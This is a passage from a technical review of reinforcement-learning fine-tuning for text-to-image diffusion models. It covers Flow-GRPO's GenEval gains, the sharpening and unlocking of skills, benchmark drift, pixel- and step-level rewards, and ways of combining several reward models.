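The test prompts did not appear in training but came from the same templates, so Liu and colleagues also tested less familiar cases. When they trained on 60 object classes and tested on the other 20, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54. The score for texture, which the reward does not measure, fell from 0.73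 to 0.72.

The reported text accuracy, which rose from 0.59 to 0.92, is the average reward rather than the share of correct signs. Zhang and Liu found that the share of signs with exactly the requested text rose from 19% to 64% on 200 of the test prompts.

### Sharpening: doing reliably what the model could already do

The trained model may score higher on GenEval because it can draw things the original never could, or only because it succeeds more often at things the original sometimes got right. To find out which, Zhang and Liu generated 32 images with each model for each of the 553 GenEval prompts. They used the same 32 seeds (sets of starting noise) for both models and turned off the extra randomness.

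Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k images satisfies the prompt. If m of n images are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. For a prompt with 2 correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 6% and pass@8 is 44%.

GenEval allows extra objects except on counting prompts. A stricter rule, which counts an image as correct only if it contains exactly the requested number of each object, lowers the original model's score from 0.64 to 0.51 and the trained model's from 0.94 to 0.91.

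| Skill | Original, pass@1 | Original, pass@32 | Trained, pass@1 | Trained, pass@32 | Original images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
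| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | more than 32 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 |

For the first four skills, the original model solved 347 of 353 prompts at least once in 32 attempts. The trained model solved hardly any more, but it needed far fewer attempts. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening. Because the original model could already solve almost all of these prompts, the results do not rule out that training could have added something new on harder ones.

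Using the same detector to pick the best of eight images from the original model, without further training, recovers 90% of the training gain on the five skills other than position. This method requires generating eight images per request and a detector that recognizes whatever the user asked for, whereas the trained model needs no detector after training. GenEval's detector covers only 80 classes of object, so best-of-n would need a different scorer for most real prompts.

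The average in the bottom row of the table can mislead. Over the whole benchmark, the original model has to generate 31 images to match one from the trained model, but the number is not close to 31 for any single skill.

### Unlocking: positions the model almost never drew

For position, by contrast, the original model got only 16% of images right, and it failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 prompts. The trained model got 94% right and solved all 31 of those prompts, with an average success rate of 93% on them. Selecting the best of eight images from the original model recovers only 41% of this gain, which Zhang and Liu call "unlocking".

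The original model often drew both objects but rarely arranged them as requested. For "a dog right of a tie" it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of the 32 images and the requested arrangement in none. For "a book above a laptop" it drew a book lying on a laptop. Over 128 attempts at each of the 31 prompts, the original model drew both objects in 28% of images, and 5% of those had the right arrangement. When the trained model drew both objects, it arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

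Whether a prompt counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts. With 128 images per prompt instead of 32, the original model solved 20 of the 31 prompts at least once. Its pass@128 on all position prompts was 0.89, up from 0.81 at 64 attempts. The trained model scored 0.94 with a single image, and another doubling of the original model's attempts might well close that gap. So the number of attempts needed to catch up does not by itself distinguish unlocking from extreme sharpening.

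Better evidence comes from comparing each prompt's success rate before and after training:

| Original successes in 32 attempts | Trained success rate, position | Trained success rate, other skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

For position, the number of successes a prompt had at the start of training made no difference to its final score. For the other skills, prompts with more successes at the start ended up with higher scores, as expected if training only made each prompt's existing successes more frequent. The model therefore seems to have learned something about positions that applies to prompts in general.

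### How success on one prompt can help another

Zhang and Liu start their explanation of the two patterns with a single group of images, from which the model can learn only through differences between the images. In the cups-and-bowl example, if every image has the wrong arrangement, the model can still learn to draw both objects, but not where to put them. GRPO also cannot make the model search more widely when every image fails, because the strength of the added noise is a fixed setting that the network does not control.

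But one network handles all the prompts. If it pays little attention to the word "left" when drawing cups and umbrellas, it probably does the same with dogs and ties, and an update that corrects one case can help the other. To first order, an update on prompt c changes the log-probability of a sampling path τ′ for another prompt by

η ∇log π(τ′) · ∇J(c)

where η is the step size, π(τ′) is the probability of the path, and J(c) is the training objective for prompt c. The change is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. A prompt can therefore improve even if none of its own images ever succeeded.

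This requires a weakness that many prompts share, some successes to learn from, and enough such prompts in the training data. Position meets all three conditions. The original model already succeeded in 16% of its images for position prompts, which made up 41% of the training samples. That large share also makes the explanation harder to confirm, because position might have improved differently just from having more training data. Counting made up 29% of the samples and showed no unlocking, but the original model could already solve nearly all the counting prompts.

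Zhang and Liu tested the explanation indirectly, without measuring the gradients. They trained their own versions of the model on a single GPU and left 20 of the 80 object classes out of the training prompts.

The first run covered all skills and used 14,000 images. The model's pass@1 on official prompts it had not seen rose from 0.51 to 0.56, almost entirely from gains on prompts that the original model could already solve. The second run was longer and used only position prompts. In the table, "unsolved prompts" are those that the original model failed in all 32 attempts.

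| Training images | Pass@1, both objects practised | Pass@1, both objects left out | Success on unsolved prompts, both practised | Success on unsolved prompts, both left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

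Sharpening came first and helped familiar and unfamiliar objects equally. The unsolved prompts began to improve later, and mainly when the model had trained on both objects. Training on the exact prompt made no measurable difference. By 78,000 images, pass@1 was 0.53 both for prompts from training and for new combinations of objects from training. The model therefore seems to learn to place particular objects, and to extend this to others more slowly, rather than learning the meaning of "left of" all at once.

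The gap may shrink with more training. There was only one such run, and it ended well short of the released model's 0.94. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with 20 unfamiliar classes, the position score rose from 0.26 to 0.84, which suggests that most of the skill eventually transfers.

### Attribute binding and text

Attribute binding showed both patterns. As in sharpening, one image from the trained model did as well as the best of eight from the original. But the trained model also solved nine of the ten prompts that the original never had, with an average success rate of 24% across the ten. Zhang and Liu would classify this skill as sharpened under GenEval's own, looser rule, because the original had failed six of the ten prompts only by drawing an extra object.

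The text results were also mixed. On the 200 sign prompts, one image from the trained model matched 12 from the original, and pass@32 rose from 0.79 to 0.97. The trained model correctly rendered, at least once, 37 of the 42 texts that the original never got right, and its average success rate across all 42 was 35%. Pass@32 rose by 0.11 for texts of up to 13 characters and by 0.26 for those of 17 or more, where the original model had more room to improve. Neither model correctly rendered "Mitochondria Powerhouse" or "E=mc²".

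### The purple bear

These comparisons measure success with GenEval's detector, which is also used to compute the training reward. Zhang and Liu did not ask people to check the images.

For "a purple bear", both the original and the trained model scored zero because they drew a purple toy bear, which the detector classifies as "teddy bear" rather than "bear". When Zhang and Liu rescored the images as teddy bears, every sampled image passed. Both models also scored zero for "a brown orange" because they drew the fruit in its usual colour. The KL penalty helps to explain why training did not change these interpretations. It penalises moving away from the original model, which includes changing what the model draws for a single word, and nothing learned from other prompts helps with that word.

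Liu and colleagues also released a version trained without the KL penalty. It drew the purple bear as an animal and passed all 32 times. For the brown orange, it drew a dried orange slice and passed 31 times. Its pass@1 over all prompts was 0.92, nearly the same as the 0.91 with the penalty.

The pictures were clearly worse, though. Every image had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. The success rate also fell on some prompts. "A cow and a horse" succeeded 9 times out of 32 with the original model but only 3 times after training without the penalty. After training with the penalty, it succeeded 30 times. On a separate set of prompts, Liu and colleagues found that an automatic quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it.

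Images of the same prompt became less varied after training, even with the penalty. Zhang and Liu compared them using DINOv2, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, and found that the average distance between images fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Wrong images tend to vary more than correct ones, so some loss of variety is expected when a model makes fewer mistakes. But the distance also fell among correct images alone, from 0.34 to 0.24. Position prompts lost the most variety. For these, the trained model set the two objects apart on a plain background in much the same layout each time.

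These results cover one image model and one training algorithm, so other models may divide differently between sharpening and unlocking.

### How far GenEval has drifted from human judgement

GenEval's agreement with people dates from 2023, and image models have changed since then. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human annotations of images that eight models made for GenEval's prompts. The figures below are percentages of correct images, without any rewriting of the prompts:

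| Model | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval now rejects many correct images from newer models. It also ranks Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people rank Gemini first. One cause is that its object detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which a dining table usually has chairs or people around it, so it can fail to recognize a table shown alone in a newer model's image. When the prompts were rewritten to be longer, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, which leaves the benchmark little room to measure progress.

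*EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for controlling image generation, found the same kind of error. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 of them correct. The review did not cover images that GenEval had accepted, so it does not measure how often the detector accepts incorrect ones.

Because of the drift, the reward penalizes some good pictures during training. The drift also makes the rise from 0.63 to 0.95 harder to interpret. GenEval scored two close relatives of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium about 5 and 7 points too low, so human raters might have scored the original model nearer to 0.70. Part of the gain may then come from drawing objects in ways that the detector recognizes more easily, such as placing them well apart on a plain background. Kamath and colleagues did not include the Flow-GRPO model, and only human ratings of its images could show how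 much of the gain comes from such changes.

Their replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements such as an object, a colour, a number or a relation. The best model got 85.3% of the individual elements right, but it got all the elements right in only 35.8% of images. That is close to the roughly 38% expected for this mix of prompts if errors were independent.

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model that answers a separate question about each element of the prompt. Kamath and colleagues compared this method with asking a single question about the whole prompt, using three generations of the same vision-language model. With the single question, each generation agreed less with people on images from text-to-image models released after it. The decline was smaller with separate questions. The researchers suggest that the answer to a question about one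 element depends less on the overall look of the image, though they expect that this method may also drift as image models change.

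## Feedback that says where and when an image went wrong

Separate questions about each element of a prompt can show that a cup is badly drawn, but not where in the picture the fault lies or at which denoising step it arose. Feedback can be specific about location or timing without being specific about attributes. For example, a method can use a single overall score as the reward at each denoising step.

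### Marking flaws on the picture

Work on locating errors in images usually starts from RichHF-18K, a dataset of 18,000 annotated images introduced in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023). The images come from Pick-a-Pic, and most are photorealistic. Three annotators clicked on each image wherever something looked implausible or did not match the prompt. Each click marked a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. The annotators also marked the words in the prompt that the image misrepresented or left out, and scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, prompt alignment, aesthetics and overall quality.

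Averaging the three sets of discs gives a heatmap, which is brightest where all three annotators saw a flaw. Liang and colleagues then trained a model on 16,000 of the images to predict every kind of feedback:

| Feedback | Agreement with annotators on test images |
|---|---|
| Plausibility score | correlation 0.693 |
| Aesthetics score | correlation 0.600 |
| Overall score | correlation 0.580 |
| Prompt alignment score | correlation 0.474 |
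| Heatmap of implausible regions | correlation 0.556 |
| Heatmap of mismatches with the prompt | correlation 0.212 |
| Misrepresented words | F1 of 43.9 |

The heatmap correlations cover only images in which annotators marked a flaw. F1 combines precision and recall. About 61% of the words the model flagged were misrepresented, but it flagged only 34% of all misrepresented words.

The model was much better at locating implausible regions than mismatches with the prompt. Liang and colleagues suggest that the labels for mismatches are noisier, partly because it is unclear how to mark something that is missing. For example, if the prompt specifies four cups and the picture has three, no particular region is wrong.

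To test whether the predictions could improve an image model, the researchers used Muse, a Google model that works differently from the Stable Diffusion models used to create the dataset. They generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts and kept the best one if its predicted plausibility exceeded a threshold. They then fine-tuned Muse on the selected images. Six annotators compared the plausibility of images from the original and fine-tuned models for 100 new prompts. The annotators judged the fine-tuned model's image better in about 52% of comparisons and worse in about 17%.

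This experiment used only the plausibility score, so it does not show that knowing where an image went wrong helps. Liang and colleagues used the heatmaps for repairs. They turned the bright regions into a mask, used Muse to repaint the masked area several times, and kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility. They left the use of heatmaps as a training reward to future work.

### A separate reward for every pixel

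Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) took that step with ImageDoctor, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on RichHF-18K. It first proposes boxes around possible flaws, then reasons about them in words, then outputs the four scores and two heatmaps.

The newer model's scores are much better than the earlier model's, especially for prompt alignment, where the correlation with annotators rose from 0.474 to 0.808. The heatmaps, which show where an image went wrong, hardly improved and are still the weakest part of the feedback. Their correlation rose from 0.556 to 0.571 for implausible regions and from 0.212 to 0.225 for mismatches.

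The training method, DenseFlow-GRPO, adds a pixel reward P based on the heatmaps to the ordinary image reward R. The advantage of image i at pixel p is

A_i(p) = [ R_i + P_i(p) − mean_j( R_j + P_j(p) ) ] / std_j( R_j + P_j(p) )

where j runs over all the images in the group. Suppose a group has two images, with image rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, and the better one has a melted cup handle that costs 0.5 at the affected pixels. At those pixels the totals are 0.3 and 0.6, so the advantage of the better image is −1 there and +1 everywhere else. Training can then reinforce the picture while discouraging the handle. To apply these advantages, Guo and colleagues split the probability of each denoising step into one factor per pixel.

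They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with different rewards and scored its images for DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts:

| Training | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| Flow-GRPO with the RichHF-18K model's scores | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| Flow-GRPO with ImageDoctor's scores | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
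| DenseFlow-GRPO with ImageDoctor's scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

The last two rows give a fair test of the effect of adding location, because both use the same judge. Adding the heatmaps raised all three measures and accounts for about a quarter of the total gain in ImageReward over the untrained model. The evidence is limited, though, because all three measures are automatic scores for the whole image. Counting malformed hands and objects, or asking people to compare the images, would test more directly whether the heatmaps removed local flaws.

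The formula also works less well when the images in a group have different layouts, because it compares the melted handle with whatever is at the same position in the other images, which may be plain tablecloth. Empty areas rarely have artifacts, so the pixel reward could favour leaving out objects that are hard to draw. The overall reward counteracts this only if it is lower when an object is missing.

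### Turning criticism into preference pairs

Location can also enter training without a heatmap. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, make a corrected copy of a flawed picture and train on the two as a pair. Their method, RPO, has four stages:

1. LLaVA-Critic, a vision-language model trained to evaluate images and answers, writes a critique of how the picture departs from its prompt.
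2. A second vision-language model turns the critique into two or three short editing instructions, such as "change the red dog to yellow".
3. ControlNet, a tool for steering an image model with an existing picture, carries out the edits while keeping most of the original.
4. A reward model decides which version is better, and the pair goes into DPO training.

Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways, so DPO can reinforce a badly drawn hand when the rest of the picture is attractive. An original image and its edited copy should differ mainly where the edit was made, so comparing them isolates the fault. This depends on precise editing, but Zhao and colleagues found that existing editing models often produced a fundamentally different picture.

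The fourth stage is necessary because only about 60% of the edited pictures scored higher than the originals on ImageReward. The others still form pairs, with the original as the preferred image.

The source of the critique also mattered. Compared with writing editing instructions directly, GPT-4o wrote worse ones after producing its own critique of the picture and much better ones after receiving LLaVA-Critic's.

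| Model | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.33 | 0.173 |
| + DPO on 100,000 human-labelled pairs | 20.66 | 0.278 |
| + DPO on 200,000 human-labelled pairs | 20.74 | 0.364 |
| + DPO on 100,000 human-labelled and 100,000 RPO pairs | 20.75 | 0.440 |
| SDXL + DPO on 100,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.92 | 0.918 |
| SDXL + DPO on 100,000 human-labelled and 100,000 RPO pairs | 21.89 | 0.935 |

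For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the synthetic pairs were at least as useful as another 100,000 pairs labelled by people. But the advantage appears mainly on ImageReward, the same score Zhao and colleagues had used to check whether edits improved a picture. For the stronger SDXL, the pairs made little difference. The experiment also lacks a control with edits unrelated to any critique, so it is unclear how much diagnosing the fault contributed.

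### One reward for every step

Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage. If an early step puts an object on the wrong side and later steps happen to correct this, a high final reward reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, also explain why steps have different jobs. For a pattern of spatial frequency k (higher means finer detail), the ratio of signal to noise at noise level t is

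SNR = ((1 − t) / t)² × 1 / k^α

where α is positive because natural images have less energy in fine detail. With α = 2, detail ten times finer than the overall layout has a ratio a hundred times lower. It becomes as clear as the layout was at t = 0.9 only when t has fallen to about 0.47. Early steps can therefore settle the composition, but not the texture of a cup.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, tried to measure how often the shared reward gives a step the wrong credit. They compared pairs of images for 400 prompts, using a preference model that can also score noisy intermediate images. In these pairs, 37% of the steps that the model judged better than their counterparts belonged to the image with the lower final reward, and 44% of the steps it judged worse belonged to the image with the higher final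 reward. Errors by the preference model would inflate both figures.

A model can eventually learn which steps to avoid even if every step gets equal credit. A step that usually harms the picture will turn up more often in below-average images, so training will discourage it on balance. But the model needs many images to separate that step's effect from those of the other steps, so better credit should mainly speed up learning.

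### Rewarding each step's improvement

Savani and colleagues' method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, and a similar one from Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, both estimate what each step contributed. An ordinary reward model cannot score the half-finished picture x_t directly, because it is still full of noise. The cheapest remedy is to remove all the predicted noise at once:

x̂_0 = x_t − t v

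where v is the network's predicted direction from image to noise. This estimate is an average of all the pictures that x_t could still become, so it is blurry early on. A better estimate comes from running the ordinary deterministic sampler from x_t to a finished picture. DenseGRPO takes all the remaining steps and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO takes five.

Let R_t be the reward of the picture completed from x_t. The step from x_t to x_(t−1) then receives the gain

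g_t = R_(t−1) − R_t

The steps' gains add up to the final reward minus the reward of the image completed from the starting noise. So the method keeps the same training goal but divides credit among the steps differently. It also removes the effect of favourable starting noise, which gives one image in a group a high final reward before any step has contributed.

Take two images of the cups and the bowl that start from the same noise and have three denoising steps each. The rewards are invented:

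| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward at the start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Estimated reward after each step | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 |
| Gain from each step | −0.1, +0.5, +0.2 | +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 |
| Advantages under Flow-GRPO | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Advantages under DenseGRPO | −1, +1, +1 | +1, −1, −1 |
| Advantages under Stepwise-Flow-GRPO | −1.17, +1.63, +0.23 | +0.70, −0.23, −1.17 |

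Image A has the higher final reward, so Flow-GRPO reinforces all three of its steps, including the first, which made the picture worse. Both newer methods discourage that step and reinforce image B's good start.

DenseGRPO normalizes each step's gain only against the same step in other images, whereas Stepwise-Flow-GRPO normalizes the gains from all steps together, so larger gains have more influence on training. In practice, the largest gains come in the early steps. Savani and colleagues found that normalizing each step separately slowed learning but led to a similar final reward.

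### Gains over Flow-GRPO

Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, each with its own reward. They also scored the quality of its images for DrawBench prompts with DeQA, an automatic measure:

| Training reward | Reward: original | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO | Quality: original | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.07 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
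| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.07 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

On every task, DenseGRPO reached a higher reward than Flow-GRPO but a lower quality score. Other measures were more favourable after training on PickScore, where ImageReward rose from 1.28 to 1.41. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a more precise signal may make it easier for the model to overfit the reward. DenseGRPO also moved slightly further from the original model, which may partly explain both the higher reward and the lower quality score.

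Some of the improvement comes from a second change, setting the noise separately for each step. Deng and colleagues saw from the gains that Flow-GRPO's fresh noise was too strong near the end of sampling, where in one example every image got worse at the same step. They therefore raised the noise at steps where gains and losses were balanced and lowered it elsewhere. With Flow-GRPO's original noise setting, DenseGRPO still beat Flow-GRPO, but by less.

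Stepwise-Flow-GRPO mainly made training faster. It needed between a third and half as many updates as Flow-GRPO to reach a given reward, but each update took longer, so total training time fell by only 20 to 40%. When both methods trained on PickScore, the resulting models scored 0.71 on GenEval with Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and 0.68 with Flow-GRPO. Without classifier-free guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the picture, both scored 0.60.

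Savani and colleagues also report a much larger gap, 0.87 compared with 0.72, after 400 GPU hours of training on the GenEval reward itself. Flow-GRPO eventually reached 0.95 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so this gap reflects each method's progress at that point rather than its final score.

### Can a reward model judge an unfinished picture?

Both methods depend on reward models trained on finished images. Deng and colleagues tested this weak point by varying how many steps they used to complete the intermediate images. Training with the one-step estimate did worse than Flow-GRPO, which has no step rewards. Two steps did better, and taking all the remaining steps did best. The full version took 19 GPU hours for 20 updates, compared with 11 for the one-step version, but it gave better results for the same training time.

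Savani and colleagues describe estimates from one to three steps as too noisy, but in their own comparison, training worked about equally well with two, five and eight steps. The two groups agree that a couple of steps can be enough, but only Deng and colleagues tested the one-step estimate in training.

Completing the picture solves the problem of blur, but the result still differs from the image the model actually makes, because it is completed without the fresh noise that the actual image receives at every later step. Deng and colleagues checked the difference with PickScore and found that it was small, and that the ranking of images stayed much the same from step to step. This is reassuring for a preference score, but it is less clear whether the same holds for a reward such as GenEval's, which can jump when the detector recognizes one more object.

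Savani and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves visible noise even in the finished training images, which makes the rewards less reliable. They replaced it with one that adds randomness without increasing the total noise. This improved both Flow-GRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO still performed better.

### Weighting and grouping steps

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of a single sampling step from the ordinary reward on the final image, without scoring intermediate pictures. It runs the sampler deterministically except at one chosen step, where it adds fresh noise. Images that share the same starting noise can then differ only because of the noise added at that step, so any difference in their rewards comes from it. A group of 24 images consists of four starting noises with six branches each.

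He and colleagues used this technique to measure how much each step matters, with 24 images for each of 200 prompts. The spread in PickScore was greatest when they added the noise in the first three steps and close to zero when they added it in the last few.

Ordinary GRPO does not reflect this. In their derivation, the size of a step's update is proportional to √(Δt (1 − t) / t), where Δt is the length of the step. For steps of equal length, an update at t = 0.1 is nine times as large as one at t = 0.9, although the late step can change much less. TempFlow-GRPO multiplies each update by the amount of noise added at that step, which makes the factor proportional to Δt alone, so steps of equal length have the same factor. This rule is fixed, whereas the gains in DenseGRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO depend on the individual image. TempFlow-GRPO learned faster than Flow-GRPO on both PickScore and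 GenEval, but its branches make sampling computationally demanding. Savani and colleagues found their own method about 1.5 times as fast per pass through the data.

Luo and colleagues go in the opposite direction. They argue that estimated step rewards are biased and that no ground truth exists to correct them. Their method, GCPO, keeps the single final reward and groups consecutive steps into chunks, which it updates as units. If ρ_t is the probability ratio that GRPO clips at each step, a chunk of n steps has the ratio

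ρ_chunk = (ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_n)^(1/n)

For example, two steps with ratios of 1.30 and 0.80 share a ratio of 1.02. This evens out the weights of the individual steps, so one badly credited step has less influence. The boundaries between chunks depend on how quickly the picture is changing.

Luo and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev with HPSv3 as the reward. The score rose from 13.80 to 15.08 with DanceGRPO, an early method similar to Flow-GRPO, and to 15.24 with GCPO. Treating all 16 steps as one chunk gave 15.14, also above DanceGRPO. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from smoother updates rather than from knowing when a fault arose.

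A small user study provides weak evidence in the same direction. For each of 40 prompts, people chose among three pictures, one from DanceGRPO and one from each of two versions of GCPO. They chose a GCPO picture 72.5% of the time, but would have done so 67% of the time by choosing at random.

One of the two versions trains more often on chunks from the early, noisy part of sampling. This raised HPSv3 further, to 15.37. But in separate runs with CLIP as the reward, the same change lowered the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.67, and in some pictures it damaged the composition. As a next step, Luo and colleagues suggest using different reward models for the early and late parts of sampling, which would connect timing with attributes.

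## Combining attribute scores into one training signal

The choice of aggregation rule determines which images training reinforces, so two developers with identical attribute scores can train quite different models.

The most common rule is a weighted sum of M rewards:

R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + … + w_M R_M

RubricRL averages the scores for ten criteria, which is a weighted sum with equal weights and a shared scale. Weighted sums cause more problems when the rewards come from different models.

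### How a weighted sum goes wrong

When rewards are simply added together, one with widely spread values outweighs one whose values lie close together. Suppose that text accuracy ranges from 0.4 to 1 within a group, and an appeal score from 0.84 to 0.90. The largest difference in appeal then counts for a tenth as much as the largest difference in text accuracy. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger gap in one training run. For one prompt, the standard deviation was 0.09 for the ICT score, which measures prompt alignment, and 0.0006 for the HP score, which measures image quality.

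Adding attribute scores together hides which attribute was good. A faithful but ugly picture that scores 0.9 on alignment and 0.3 on appeal gets the same total as an attractive but unfaithful one that scores 0.3 on alignment and 0.9 on appeal. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that for any number of rewards, outputs with equal totals get equal updates if GRPO adds the rewards first.

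When two rewards conflict, the totals may be nearly equal, and GRPO then divides by a tiny standard deviation. In a group of two, totals of 1.20 and 1.21 become advantages of −1 and +1, even if the difference is only noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in training models to answer questions about images.

Weights that suit one set of prompts can fail on another. Suppose a developer tunes them on prompts for long signs, where text accuracy typically varies by 0.2 and appeal by 0.01. A weight of 1 on text accuracy and 20 on appeal makes both count equally. On prompts for a single short word, text accuracy might vary by 0.02 and appeal by 0.03. With the same weights, appeal would count thirty times as much as text accuracy.

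### Normalizing each reward before adding

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-GRPO*, address the difference in spread by computing a separate advantage for each reward and then averaging:

A_i = (1/M) Σ_m w_m (R_m,i − mean_m) / std_m

Here mean_m and std_m are the mean and standard deviation of reward m within the group. The table applies this to four invented images of a shop sign, with equal weights:

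| Image | Text accuracy | Appeal | Raw sum | Advantage from raw sum | Text, normalized | Appeal, normalized | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.84 | +1.31 | +1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.68 | +0.53 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.86 | 1.46 | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.30 | −1.31 | −1.34 | +1.34 | 0 |

The raw sum ranks the images by text accuracy alone, so training on it would mainly reinforce image A, the least attractive. After normalization, training would reinforce image B, which is above average on both rewards.

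Images A and D, which have opposite strengths, still get the same advantage. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation amounts to a weighted sum with weights w_m / std_m, recalculated for every group so that they adapt to the prompt. But any weighted sum gives some very different images the same score.

The drawback of this method is that it amplifies noise in a reward that hardly varies. Suppose all four signs are equally attractive and the appeal scores of A to D are 0.870, 0.871, 0.869 and 0.870. The normalized scores are then 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. This meaningless difference of 0.001 moves image B, with an advantage of +0.93, ahead of image A, which has the perfect text but an advantage of +0.67.

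The tiny constant in the denominator helps only if the noise is small compared with it. Ban and colleagues instead calculate each reward's standard deviation over a whole batch, which for one of their models is 48 prompts with 24 images each. A reward that barely varies for one prompt then has little influence on the training signal for that prompt. *GDPO* (2026), tested on tasks such as mathematical reasoning, normalizes within the group as Lyu and colleagues do. It then rescales the combined advantages over the batch so they do not grow as developers add rewards.

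Lyu and colleagues tested their method on prompts for text in one of ten colours. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text accuracy, text colour and PickScore. They divided PickScore by 26 to bring it close to the scale of the other two, but a one-point gain in PickScore still raised the reward by only 0.04.

| Training | Text colour | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
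| Flow-GRPO, plain sum | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO, without dividing by M | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

Training on the plain sum of the scores improved text and colour but did little for PickScore, as expected given PickScore's narrow spread. Multi-GRPO tripled the gain in PickScore with almost no loss in the other two. It also splits each denoising run into several branches, but branching alone raised PickScore only modestly.

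In the last row, leaving out the division by M triples the advantages without changing which images they favour, yet all three scores improved. Larger advantages also make the KL penalty relatively weaker. The size of the updates therefore matters too, and a fairer comparison would have tuned it for the plain sum as well.

### Keeping only pairs without a trade-off

Developers using DPO can avoid some trade-offs by leaving out the pairs that contain them. Xu and colleagues' multi-dimensional preference optimization (MPO) keeps a pair only if one image scores at least as high as the other on all five of VisionReward's dimensions. It would discard a pair of violinist images in which one has better hands and the other has brighter colours.

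To train SDXL, the researchers generated eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, giving about 1.76 million possible pairs. The rule discarded 57% of these, leaving 760,000, and almost every prompt still had at least one usable pair. If the five dimensions were independent and never tied, one image would win on all of them in only 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%, of pairs. The rule keeps far more because images that are good in one way tend to be good in others, and many scores are tied.

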